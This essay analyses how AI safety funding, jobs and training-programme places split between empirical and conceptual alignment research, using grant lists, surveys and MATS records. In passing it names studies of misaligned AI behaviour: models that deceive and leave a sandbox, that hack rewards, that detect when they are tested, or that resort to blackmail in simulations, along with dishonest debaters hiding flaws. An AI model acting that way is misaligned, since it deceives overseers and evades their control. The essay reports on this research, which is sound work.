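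The annual shallow reviews ran into the same difficulty. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) aimed to help funders see what had already been funded and how much, "but this proves to be hard". It gives exact sums for some small groups, such as $74,000 for Simplex and $700,050 for Timaeus. For evaluations, which it puts at more than 100 FTEs, it gives only "N/A. Tens of millions?" Adding up the known sums would therefore miss most of the money. The 2025 edition stopped collating funding figures, according to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety.

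### What the funders publish

Four funders publish lists that someone could try to sort by type of research:

| Funder | Amount | Date | Recipient | Description of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Each grant | Yes | Yes | A title and a focus area |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Each recipient | Year of the round | Yes | Usually "General support" |
| Manifund (regrants) | Each grant, mostly rounded | Month | Project title | The title, plus a line and some comments for the largest projects |
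| Alignment Project | Total and range | One announcement | List of awardees | A few paragraphs each for three of 60 projects |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from 2026, puts its public AI safety grants in 2025 at $400 million across 226 grants, and notes that its nonpublic total is unknown. A typical title in Open Philanthropy's database is "Forecasting Research Institute — General Support", for $10,080,000. The focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" includes a $2,320,000 grant for advocacy, so it doesn't even separate research from campaigning. The categories in Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* are technical safety, governance, capacity building and new projects suited to short timelines, and any of them could include both experiments and arguments.

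The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends that the investor Jaan Tallinn give $34.33 million, mostly for general support. The amounts are recommendations, not payments, and about $9.7 million is in pledges that Tallinn will pay only if other donors also give.

The Long-Term Future Fund made grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000, many of them to the independent researchers whom staff counts tend to miss. Its payout reports would have been a useful check on those counts, but according to the bulletin, the fund had not posted one in a long time. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces that a new Transformative AI Fund has replaced it.

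The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with governments, companies and charities. The institute's announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, gives a total of £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Single grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Its *Our priority research areas* orders the areas roughly "from most theoretical to most empirical", which could help classify the projects, but the announcement doesn't assign the 60 projects to those areas.

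Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, has a £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. That single total covers both mathematics and software, so it can't be divided without the amounts of the individual awards.

### A breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024, seems to be the only published breakdown with a category for theory. It covers Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, excluding policy, and assigns each grant a focus area, usually from its name alone. It then groups the focus areas into five clusters: "Empirical", "Theory", "Forecasting & Evaluating", "Fieldbuilding" and "Other". The post warns that some grants are misclassified.

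The clusters' shares appear only in charts, but the text gives enough to set an upper limit on funding for theory. Open Philanthropy made $28 million of technical safety grants in 2024, and 68 percent of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks. Theory can't have received more than the remaining 32 percent, or about $9 million, and must have received much less, because that money also funded interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting and training programmes.

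The cluster names are easy to misread. Evaluations are empirical work because they rely on data from AI systems, but the writer grouped them with forecasting. Comparing only the "Empirical" and "Theory" clusters would leave out two-thirds of the money, nearly all of it for empirical work.

The total without evaluations also fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. A $1 million theory grant would have been 1.6 percent of the 2022 total and 9.3 percent of the 2024 one. Including evaluation grants, most of which came from one call for proposals on benchmarks in 2024, lowers that year's share to 3.6 percent. Transformer gives a different 2024 total of about $12 million for "technical alignment and oversight projects", of which the same grant would be 8.3 percent.

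### Choosing a round to code

The Alignment Project would be the best round to code, because all of it is alignment research. Published descriptions of six of its projects show how the coding would go. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, for example, are using the economics of incentives and information to model how an AI system adapts to its users, which is formal theory. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli plan to test a training method whose results should be easier to predict, which is empirical. LawZero, a nonprofit, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This project is mixed because it combines a safety argument with building and training a system.

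Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects. One is a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, which is formal work. The other is about what data agents need to reflect honest human preferences. Either theorems or experiments could answer that question, so the project's category is unclear. The sixth project, at the ELLIS Institute (2026), is an empirical study of whether models can detect when they are being tested.

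Two of the six projects are formal, two are empirical, one is mixed and one is unclear. Six projects out of 60 are too few for an estimate, and the institute picked three of them to illustrate the range of the portfolio. Still, they suggest that formal theory makes up a larger share of this round than of the staff counts. None of the six descriptions gives the size of the grant.

The next best choice is the latest cycle of Manifund's regranting programme, in which Manifund gives experts a budget to grant as they see fit. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists all 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026, worth about $2.0 million. Most of the titles of research projects are specific enough to judge, but many of the grants have nothing to do with research. The rule has three steps:

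1. Keep a grant if its title or description points to technical AI safety research, to software for such research, or to a group that does it. Leave out training, events, travel, media, websites, governance, strategy and subjects other than AI. If the title is only a name that could belong to a research project, keep it.
2. Code the grant as empirical if the entry names an experiment, a test, a measurement or a tool for these. Code it as formal if it names proofs or a mathematical theory, and as conceptual if it names a question that people would have to settle mainly by argument. Use "mixed" if it names two kinds of work, and "unclear" if it names none.
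3. Count each row as one grant, even if several rows pay for the same project.

These are the 58 grants that remain, under shortened titles, with the number of grants in brackets where there was more than one:

| Code | Projects |
|---|---|
| Empirical | AuditBench; Agent Island (2); LLMMatrix (2); Φ-Arena; Subliminal Learning; Awareness-conditioned emergent misalignment; FragGuard; Mitigating Reward Hacking; Offensive Cyber Horizons; Isolating CBRN (weapons) Knowledge (3); Inspect Evals (3); software for Inspect (2); AI scam research (3); evaluation awareness metrics; SAELens; TransformerLens (3); CoT Faithfulness; Implicit planning; LLMs deceiving and leaving a sandbox; Split Personality Training (2); Hallucination Detector; Bayesian modelling of capabilities; thebes' model tinkering (3) |
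| Formal | None |
| Conceptual | Acausal research and interventions (4) |
| Mixed | Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics |
| Unclear | Lyptus Research (2); Transluce (4); Synthesizing Standalone World-Models; CaML (2); Systems that "give a damn" (2); Coordinal Research (2); framework for human control of agents; Luthien; Seer |

The totals are below. Since Manifund rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand dollars, the last digits mean little.

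| Code | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 37 | 63.8% | $295,750 | 42.0% |
| Formal | 0 | 0.0% | $0 | 0.0% |
| Conceptual | 4 | 6.9% | $80,000 | 11.4% |
| Mixed | 1 | 1.7% | $10,000 | 1.4% |
| Unclear | 16 | 27.6% | $317,719 | 45.2% |
| Total | 58 | 100% | $703,469 | 100% |

All four conceptual grants went to one project, on how AI systems should handle acausal interactions. These are situations in which agents can't affect or contact each other but still base their choices on reasoning about what the others will choose. If we count projects instead of grants, one of the 34 is conceptual, or 3 percent. If the "interventions" in that project's title turned out to be mainly experiments, the conceptual share would be zero.

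### The doubtful cases

Lyptus Research accounts for almost half of the unclear money. Its $150,000 grant is bridge funding, described as for "An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia". Transluce's project is about "scalable democratic oversight", which could mean building tools or working out what democratic oversight would require. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, a $40,000 project, could be mathematics or engineering.

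Some of the decisions to code grants as empirical are debatable too. TransformerLens and SAELens are software libraries that researchers use to look inside models, and Inspect is a tool for running evaluations. Paying for software isn't quite the same as paying for an experiment. Other grants coded as empirical concern scams, weapons knowledge, cyberattacks and malicious users. These grants count as technical AI safety but not strictly as alignment.

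The total excludes AI Digest, which received seven grants worth $97,000, because it makes explainers and demonstrations for the public. One of its demonstrations, the Agent Village, is also a way to observe AI agents at work, and the regrantor Joel Becker valued it partly as a form of evaluation.

The most important exclusion is Forethought, which received $365,000 in five grants for research on "how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems". The rule classifies this work as strategy, so it isn't counted. But Ethan Perez, who gave $100,000 of the money, wrote that Forethought's work was among the biggest influences on his own safety research. Someone who counts broad argument about advanced AI as conceptual alignment research would have good reason to include Forethought.

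| Change to the coding | Conceptual share of grants | Conceptual share of money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| Standalone world-models are formal theory (wide sense) | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Software tools are left out | 8.2% | 13.1% |
| Research on misuse is left out | 8.0% | 13.0% |
| AI Digest is included as empirical | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| Forethought is included as conceptual | 14.3% | 41.6% |
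| All unclear grants are conceptual | 34.5% | 56.5% |

The share of grants is fairly stable except under the last two changes, but the share of money depends heavily on how Forethought and Lyptus are treated. Even a perfect coding would be weak evidence about the field as a whole, because the entire round is worth about half a percent of what Coefficient Giving publicly granted for AI safety in 2025, and a few regrantors with particular interests chose most of the projects.

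### General support

For larger funders, the main obstacle is that they usually fund an organization and not a project, so a coder has to make assumptions about how the money was used. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigned one or two causes to each of 89 organizations on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, based on their websites. It found that about $29.4 million went to AI but didn't divide that money by type of research.

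A coder could instead classify grants by what is known about each recipient. Three recipients are easy to identify as theoretical: the Agent Foundations Field Network, with $244,000 in two awards; CORAL, with $140,000; and John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, with $258,000. Together they received 2.2 percent of the AI money. The entries for Eisenstat Research Program, David Lorell and James Payor, which total $1,025,000, list no subject. If these three also do theory, the share rises to 5.7 percent.

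MIRI received another $1,607,000 for general support. Counting MIRI as a theoretical institute would put theory's share at 11.1 percent, although McAleese now lists it as an advocacy group. These are shares of all AI funding, including policy and journalism, so theory's share of technical research funding would be higher.

The column for the receiving charity can also mislead. Wentworth and Lorell receive their funding through Lightcone Infrastructure, their fiscal sponsor (a charity that accepts donations on behalf of others). Lightcone also runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so coding grants by receiving charity would misclassify $488,000 of research funding as support for websites.

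### Large grants and money that moves twice

Grants vary so much in size that a single one can change a year's result. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, whose founders plan both theory and experiments, equals 40 percent of its public AI safety grants in 2025. By the bulletin's forecast, Coefficient Giving will give about $1 billion in 2026. Coding the Resolution grant as formal theory rather than empirical work would raise the wide conceptual share of that total by 16 percentage points. If the share were measured by number of grants, the choice would barely change it.

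Similarly, in Britain, if all of ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI went to formal theory and none of the Alignment Project's £27 million did, formal theory would have 69 percent of the two programmes' combined funding. Both assumptions are too extreme, but nobody can say by how much without data on the individual awards.

The timing of grants also makes yearly totals uneven. The ELLIS Institute's grant will support five full-time researchers for two years, but a table organized by award date would count the whole grant in one year. Averaging over several years reduces this problem but doesn't settle how to classify the largest grants.

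Adding up several funders' records can also count the same money twice. *EA Funds organisational update* reports that Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.5 million in matching donations. The fund then made grants to researchers, so both funders' records can include the same money. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give $20 million in 2026, is likely to create the same problem. Its first money comes from Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors.

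Double counting distorts the split only when the money that moves twice goes to a different mix of research than the rest, or when a coder misreads the first transfer. Suppose a funder gives $9 million to experimental groups and $1 million to a regrantor, who passes half of it to conceptual researchers and half to experimenters. The true conceptual share is 5 percent. Counting both the grant to the regrantor and the regrants gives $0.5 million out of $11 million, or 4.5 percent. If the coder also labels the regrantor conceptual because of its reputation, the share rises to 13.6 percent.

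### Computing and company budgets

Computing costs can lower the conceptual share of recorded grant money, depending on how the computing is funded. The Alignment Project, for example, can supply cloud computing and credits for commercial models on top of its cash grants. Suppose a conceptual project and an experimental project each spend £400,000 on salaries, and the experimental one also needs £400,000 of computing. The conceptual project's share is 33 percent if the grant covers the computing, but 50 percent if the funder provides the computing separately and records only the cash.

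In the Manifund round, conceptual work made up a larger share of the money than of the number of grants. The four conceptual grants averaged $20,000 and the empirical ones about $8,000. With grants this small, many of the experimenters presumably had salaries or computing from other sources, which the grant records don't list.

The biggest omission is what AI companies spend on their own research. Their donations are visible, such as OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, but their internal safety budgets aren't in any grant database. Arb Research puts Google DeepMind's explicit spending in 2024 at £1.3 billion, excluding most of the computing costs for its Gemini models. If 2 percent of that went to safety research, it would be £26 million, about as much as the whole first round of the Alignment Project.

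The companies' published safety research is nearly all empirical, so leaving out their budgets makes the conceptual share of money look too high. To use invented figures, if grants for technical safety total $100 million a year and 10 percent goes to conceptual work, adding $200 million of company research that is 3 percent conceptual would lower the combined share to 5.3 percent. Only the companies could supply the real figures for their part.

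## Asking researchers, employers and training programmes

Researchers' work, their opinions about the field and their employers' vacancies are separate facts, but people often cite one as if it were another. Someone who runs evaluations may think the field needs more theory, while her employer only wants to hire engineers. The evidence on opinions and vacancies is fairly clear. Alignment researchers rated theory the least promising group of approaches in 2024, and most employers wanted people who run experiments. There is less evidence on what researchers do, and the best of it covers newcomers. In a MATS cohort from early 2026, about 11 to 13 percent of the technical projects were theoretical, compared with 2 to 7 percent of staff in McAleese's count.

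### An expert's impression

Around the end of 2021, a reader of Neel Nanda's overview of alignment research asked him how researchers and money were divided between approaches. Nanda, who had recently joined Anthropic, replied that the distribution was definitely uneven and depended on which resource one cared about. He said a lot of safety work at AI companies went into aligning language models, mostly with human feedback, and used a great deal of money and engineering time. The two other large groups of researchers he named were MIRI, which mostly did "deconfusion" (trying to make vague problems clear), and CHAI, which did many things, perhaps most often training AI systems with assistance games. He described most other areas as fairly small.

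He gave no numbers, and "large" may partly reflect how well known these groups were. In McAleese's count from the following year, MIRI and ARC together had only 12 of 277 technical FTEs. The answer is also out of date, since MIRI has closed its technical research.

### What researchers find promising

In early 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). For each respondent with current funding for alignment research, the company donated $40 to a charity of the respondent's choice.

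Berg and colleagues asked respondents to rate, on a five-point scale, how promising they found research directions taken from the 2023 shallow review. Evaluations and interpretability came first, followed by work on current training methods, such as fine-tuning and preventing deception. Plans to have AI solve the alignment problem came next, and theory, which included corrigibility and provably safe designs, came last. Respondents also predicted how the others would answer, and got the order right.

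These ratings can't be converted into shares of effort, because nobody asked respondents to divide a budget and they could rate every direction as promising. They also tended to doubt that current research covers the plausible approaches well, so some may have rated theory lowest and still wanted more of it. The write-up covers respondents' seniority, politics and personalities, but not how many work on each direction.

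Berg and colleagues warn against concluding that people should stop doing theory. They expect most of the neglected approaches their company favours would count as theory, so they had little reason to exaggerate how unpopular theory is.

The sample is a bigger concern. A commenter on AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* gave up on the questionnaire because it was too long, and suspected that those who finished it were more junior and less involved in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of respondents had funding and about 75 percent had done alignment work for more than a year. The respondents' choice of charities gives the commenter's suspicion some support, since 63 of the 93 researchers whose choices AE Studio lists picked AI Safety Camp or MATS, which both help people enter the field.

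Recruiting on LessWrong would be expected to bring in too many theorists, because they post there and on the Alignment Forum. Theory was still rated lowest, and correcting for an excess of theorists would lower its rating further. But the employers that respondents named don't include MIRI or ARC, then the best-known theoretical groups. Some respondents didn't name an employer, so a few people from these groups may have taken part. If none did, their absence probably had little effect on theory's rating. For example, if theory's average rating was 0 on a scale from −2 to +2, adding 12 theorists who all gave it the top score would raise the average to 0.18.

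Ryan Kidd of MATS commented that the programme's applicants and prospective mentors for summer 2024, who were from the same circles, also favoured research on understanding existing models and put theory last. He counted cooperative AI as theory, although he noted that some of it is mainly empirical.

### Whom employers want to hire

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues conducted 31 anonymous interviews for MATS with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, policy experts and others. They sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Connectors link experiments to theory and propose new research agendas. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most as managers and communicators.

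| Employer or funder | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies had a backlog of experiments, along with questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Funders wanted more proposals within a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Universities also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than the companies and small groups did. Few organizations were looking for Connectors, but many applicants to training programmes hoped to become one.

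These answers describe the next hire rather than the existing staff. As yams and colleagues explain, most small groups form around the vision of one Connector, who then needs people to pursue it. A group with one such founder and nine Iterators is 10 percent Connectors, but it may never advertise for another Connector.

Most Connectors can design and run experiments, and they use theory to decide which experiments are worth running, so "Connector" also doesn't mean "conceptual researcher". A mathematician who never runs experiments doesn't clearly fit any of the three types. According to yams and colleagues, it is often impossible to sort experienced researchers, because people's abilities tend to converge with experience.

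In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 more hiring managers, research leads and funders. Employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experimental work. The interviewer added in the comments that AI companies now want something closer to a mixture of the two types. If these companies hire that way, a survey of vacancies could show rising demand for conceptual skill even though the people hired still spend most of their time on experiments.

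MATS describes the second round as "not a quantitative study", and neither report gives the number of interviewees behind each answer. MATS also chose whom to interview. Kidd later described the 31 interviewees on the podcast Into AI Safety as leaders or hiring managers at the major AI safety labs. A theorist who works alone on a grant has no hiring manager, so interviews like these probably understate the demand for conceptual work, though the funders' answers suggest that they don't understate it by much.

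### What newcomers work on

Programme records show what people have signed up for or finished, so they depend less on opinion. MATS (2026) lists the posters from its winter 2026 cohort, which had 87 fellows and more than 50 mentors. Seventeen were on interpretability, 13 on oversight and control, 8 on governance, 6 on agency, 6 on evaluations and 4 on security.

Excluding governance leaves 46 technical posters, and the 6 on agency are 13 percent of these. Most of the 6 look like formal theory, such as one that derives lower bounds on the information about the world that a system needs to guarantee safety. Another, on finding contradictions in models' written reasoning, is probably empirical, and leaving it out lowers the share to 11 percent. Only one is clearly an informal argument, that an AI modelled on the brain could be misaligned even with the right drives. The conceptual share in the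 narrow sense, which counts only informal argument, is therefore about 2 percent, unless posters in the other categories also rest on argument.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* breaks down summer 2026 applications by track. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the same person can be counted in more than one row.

| Track | Applied | Ranked by a mentor or group | Offered a place | Share of the 126 offers |
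|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 147 | 107 | 85% |
| Theory | 687 | 75 | 36 | 29% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 25 | 20 | 16% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 30 | 17 | 13% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 14 | 6 | 5% |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 189 | 126 | 100% |

Of the 126 people with offers, 36 (29 percent) chose Theory, but at least 17 of those also chose Empirical, because only 19 of the 126 had not. At most 15 percent of the offers therefore went to people who chose Theory but not Empirical. Someone who chose both may have received an offer from an interpretability group and never written a proof, so the 29 percent figure doesn't measure how much of the cohort does theory.

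The overlap also shows how much the figures depend on the way people describe themselves. Applicants can easily tick another box, and doing so may improve their odds, which inflates the figure for Theory. Fewer would have chosen Theory if each applicant had been allowed only one track, but nobody can tell how many fewer. People who do both kinds of work also have reasons to stress different sides of it to different audiences. Employers mostly want Iterators, so job applicants have reason to mention their experiments. Among other researchers, having a complete model of how advanced AI could cause harm seems to carry high status, according to yams and colleagues.

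A shortage of places may be limiting the number of new theorists. Among applicants whom at least one mentor or group ranked, 73 percent of those who chose Empirical received an offer, compared with 48 percent of those who chose Theory. Of the 63 people on the waiting list, 39 had chosen Theory. Some of those 39 may have been waiting for places in empirical groups, so this isn't conclusive.

MATS's *Summer 2026* gives totals of 120 fellows and 100 mentors but doesn't divide them by track. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* covers 34 mentors or groups open to empirical applicants: 13 work on control and oversight, 11 on dangerous capabilities, 8 on interpretability, 2 on security and 1 on other topics, with one counted twice. In the interpretability groups, mathematical ability best predicted whether an applicant was ranked, so a mathematical background is a poor sign that someone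 does formal theory.

### Programmes devoted to theory

Counting only MATS would miss many new theorists. Iliad (2026) offers fellowships in applied mathematics for alignment and planned four cohorts starting between September and December 2026. Its announcement doesn't include the number of places, which makes a large difference to theory's share. The winter and summer 2026 cohorts at MATS have a total of 207 fellows. If 25 of them (12 percent) do theory, adding four Iliad cohorts of five people each would raise theory's share to 20 percent, and four cohorts of ten would raise it to 26 percent.

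Those figures overstate theory's share among newcomers as a whole, because they leave out other programmes that train experimenters. Anthropic's fellows, for instance, tested 16 models in simulated companies to see whether the models would resort to harmful behaviour such as blackmail. Assuming 100 more fellows of this kind and Iliad cohorts of ten, theory's share falls back to 19 percent. Some of Iliad's fellows may also run experiments.

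Interdisciplinary programmes are harder to classify. The PIBBSS fellowship brings in people from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy. It has about 20 fellows each summer, according to Principles of Intelligence's *Connecting scientists*. A philosopher in the programme might write an argument, while a neuroscientist might apply laboratory methods to a neural network.

Iliad expected 150 to 200 people at a mathematical alignment conference in August 2026, according to *Announcing*. That is several times the 12 to 40 FTEs that McAleese's table lists at theoretical and mixed groups. Many of those attending were probably students, academics or experimenters with an interest in mathematics, but the expected turnout still suggests that many more people are interested in theory than have jobs in it.

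### Why newcomers differ from the whole field

Programme records cover the people who enter the field in a given period. The number and mix of researchers in the field also depend on who was already there and how long people stay. A MATS fellowship lasts 10 to 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months, and a fellow who writes a theoretical paper during that time may take an experimental job afterwards.

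To see how much this matters, we can start from the higher figure in McAleese's table, 40 conceptual researchers out of 604, or 6.6 percent, and treat each FTE as one person. If 200 newcomers arrived, 25 of them (12.5 percent) theorists, and everyone stayed, the conceptual share would rise to 8.1 percent. If 60 percent of the new experimenters but only 20 percent of the new theorists found lasting work, it would fall to 6.3 percent. These retention rates are invented, but employers' preference for Iterators makes a difference in this direction plausible.

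Newcomers' research topics can also change faster than the field's. Interpretability featured in 52 percent of presentations in an earlier MATS cohort and accounted for 31 percent of posters in the winter 2026 cohort. The counts aren't quite comparable, since a presentation could feature interpretability without having it as its main subject. But a different set of mentors can change a cohort's projects within months, while researchers already in the field don't all change subject.

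Following fellows into their later jobs would give actual retention rates for theorists and experimenters. MATS has surveyed its alumni, but warns that answering was voluntary and that the responses skew towards engaged and successful people (MATS, 2026). If theorists leave the field more often, as the hiring interviews suggest they might, such a survey would miss many of them and make theory's share of the alumni look too high.

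## Why many projects fit neither label

Every estimate of the split depends on someone classifying projects, and the result can change with the rule they use. The evidence rule classifies a project by what its main conclusions rest on, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used it when they coded papers. The time rule classifies a project by what the researchers spend their time on, which a count of FTEs ought to measure. Under the purpose rule, a project is empirical if it aims to produce a method or measurement for use on AI systems, and conceptual in the wide sense if it aims to clarify a problem or what a solution would require.

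### Debate as a way to supervise AI

In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI system, and the verdict serves as a reward in training. In some versions, the debaters keep splitting a hard question into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can settle. A dishonest debater can abuse this by splitting an easy question into pieces so difficult that neither side can find the flaw.

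Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a protocol that removes the advantage of this trick. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If the prover has hidden a flaw that neither system can locate, the estimator can assign low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any of them is wrong.

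Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win this game if it has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even without stability, using about as much computation as its opponent. The work counts as formal theory under the evidence rule and presumably under the time rule too, but it counts as empirical under the purpose rule because the protocol is a way to train AI systems.

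Other researchers run debates and measure the results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over pairs of statements about little-known technologies. Their experiments had 507 human participants in all. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer didn't help. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that fall could be due to chance.

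*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems, where a computer can check the answer. One model proposed a solution and another chose whether to agree with it. The debate helped a weaker judge in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

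These experiments are empirical by all three rules, but neither tests the theorem. The debaters in Carro's study defended positions the researchers assigned, and no estimator gave probabilities. Elasky and colleagues state that their protocol differs from the theoretical ones. Giving debate research a single label would therefore misdescribe half of it.

Theory and experiment influence each other. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem of hidden flaws emerged in earlier experiments, so an observation prompted the proof. Theory also led to an experiment when Carro and colleagues tested a proposal that juries would be harder to mislead than single judges. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but no way of combining AI judges improved accuracy significantly.

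### ARC's search for explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate, by analysing a neural network itself, how often it would behave catastrophically, without waiting for the behaviour to appear in tests. ARC calls this "theoretical research" on its website, and both McAleese's table and the shallow review classify it as theory.

One of its recent papers, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), is hard to classify as empirical or conceptual. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run many random inputs through it and take the mean. The paper's method instead passes a summary of the input distribution through the network, layer by layer. The summary consists of averages, covariances and higher-order quantities called cumulants, which record how far the distribution departs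 from a bell curve.

They prove that for random networks of fixed depth and large enough width *n*, their best algorithm can reach a given small error about *n* times faster than sampling. The proof assumes a convenient kind of activation function (the step that makes a layer's output non-linear) and doesn't establish how wide the network must be. Experiments help with both gaps. In networks 256 units wide with ReLU, a standard activation function that the proof doesn't cover, the method beat sampling over a huge range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The project needed experiments to show that the method works at realistic widths and a proof to show that its advantage keeps growing as networks get wider.

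The paper is mixed under the evidence rule and probably mixed under the time rule. It is empirical under the purpose rule because Wu and colleagues hope that people will use such estimates to train safer networks.

The rest of the agenda adds informal argument. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of its researchers, acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for the explanations it wants. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good score for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned that hope into a precise conjecture. ARC's estimates also chain together heuristic assumptions, such as treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. Such an estimate is neither a theorem nor a measurement, so it doesn't fit the evidence rule well.

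In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who now leads ARC, describes its central hypothesis as "philosophically bold". He also calls the project a falsifiable technical bet, and thinks that if it fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

### Singular learning theory applied to training

Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, as in neural networks. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. The volume of settings near a trained network whose error is within a small amount ε of the network's own shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ as ε shrinks. If the data determine all *d* parameters, λ is *d*/2, and every direction in which the parameters can move freely lowers it. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability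 at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compare λ to how far a machine's parts can move without changing what the machine does.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use the theory to choose training data. The theory predicts that when two solutions fit the data equally well, an ideal Bayesian learner will favour the one with the lower coefficient. So they derived a formula for which examples to add to raise the coefficient of the solution they don't want.

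Wang and Murfet ran their test on small networks that judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly formed. Two rules fit the training data: checking that the parentheses nest properly, and counting whether there are as many closing as opening ones. They added strings that were almost nested, which should disfavor the nesting rule. All 100 networks they retrained then learned the counting rule. Accuracy on strings that only the nesting rule gets right fell from an average of 31 percent to 0.4 percent.

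Adding strings with almost equal counts pushed the networks the other way, to 50 percent, as intended. But the coefficient of the counting solution fell when it should have risen, and the change worked only because the coefficient of the nesting solution fell further. The derivation also assumes that ordinary training tends to produce the same solutions the Bayesian learner favors, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis and not a theorem. Their conclusion ultimately rests on the retraining, so *Patterning* is empirical by the evidence rule. It is also empirical by the purpose rule and probably mixed by the time rule.

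Ji and colleagues used the same theory for a different purpose, to find out whether it picks out the parts of a language model that do a particular job. They altered parts of Pythia-1B and watched the output to identify which ones match brackets. They then measured how tightly training had constrained each part at 154 points in the process. The two measures tended to change together, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, though much of this was a trend shared across the whole model. The conclusion rests on data, but the purpose is to find out whether two theories describe the same thing, so the purpose rule would classify this experiment as conceptual.

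### Written safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The developers would train it with debate and keep training it while it is in use. Its claims call for very different kinds of support:

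| Claim in the sketch | Support it would need |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game well | Proof |
| Training has levelled off | Observation of the training run |
| Splitting questions into subclaims tends to lead to the truth | Theoretical argument |
| Human judges don't make large systematic errors | Trial debates |
| Small errors in the probabilities won't change the outcome | Not known; the evidence box is blank |

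Buhl and colleagues describe this as the first safety case sketch whose central evidence is theory about training, where earlier sketches used test results. The sketch is conceptual in the narrow sense by the evidence and time rules, because they supply none of the proofs or trials. It is also conceptual by the purpose rule, because they wrote it to find out which evidence is missing. A finished safety case for a real product would be harder to label, because it would be written to decide whether to use the system, and much of its evidence would come from tests.

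People also disagree about what safety cases are for. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for using them mainly to justify a system after development, rather than to reduce hazards throughout the system's life, as engineers in safety-critical industries do.

The table below shows the labels side by side. The time column is a guess based on what each paper contains, since none of them reports working hours.

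| Work | Evidence rule | Time rule | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate | Formal | Formal | Empirical |
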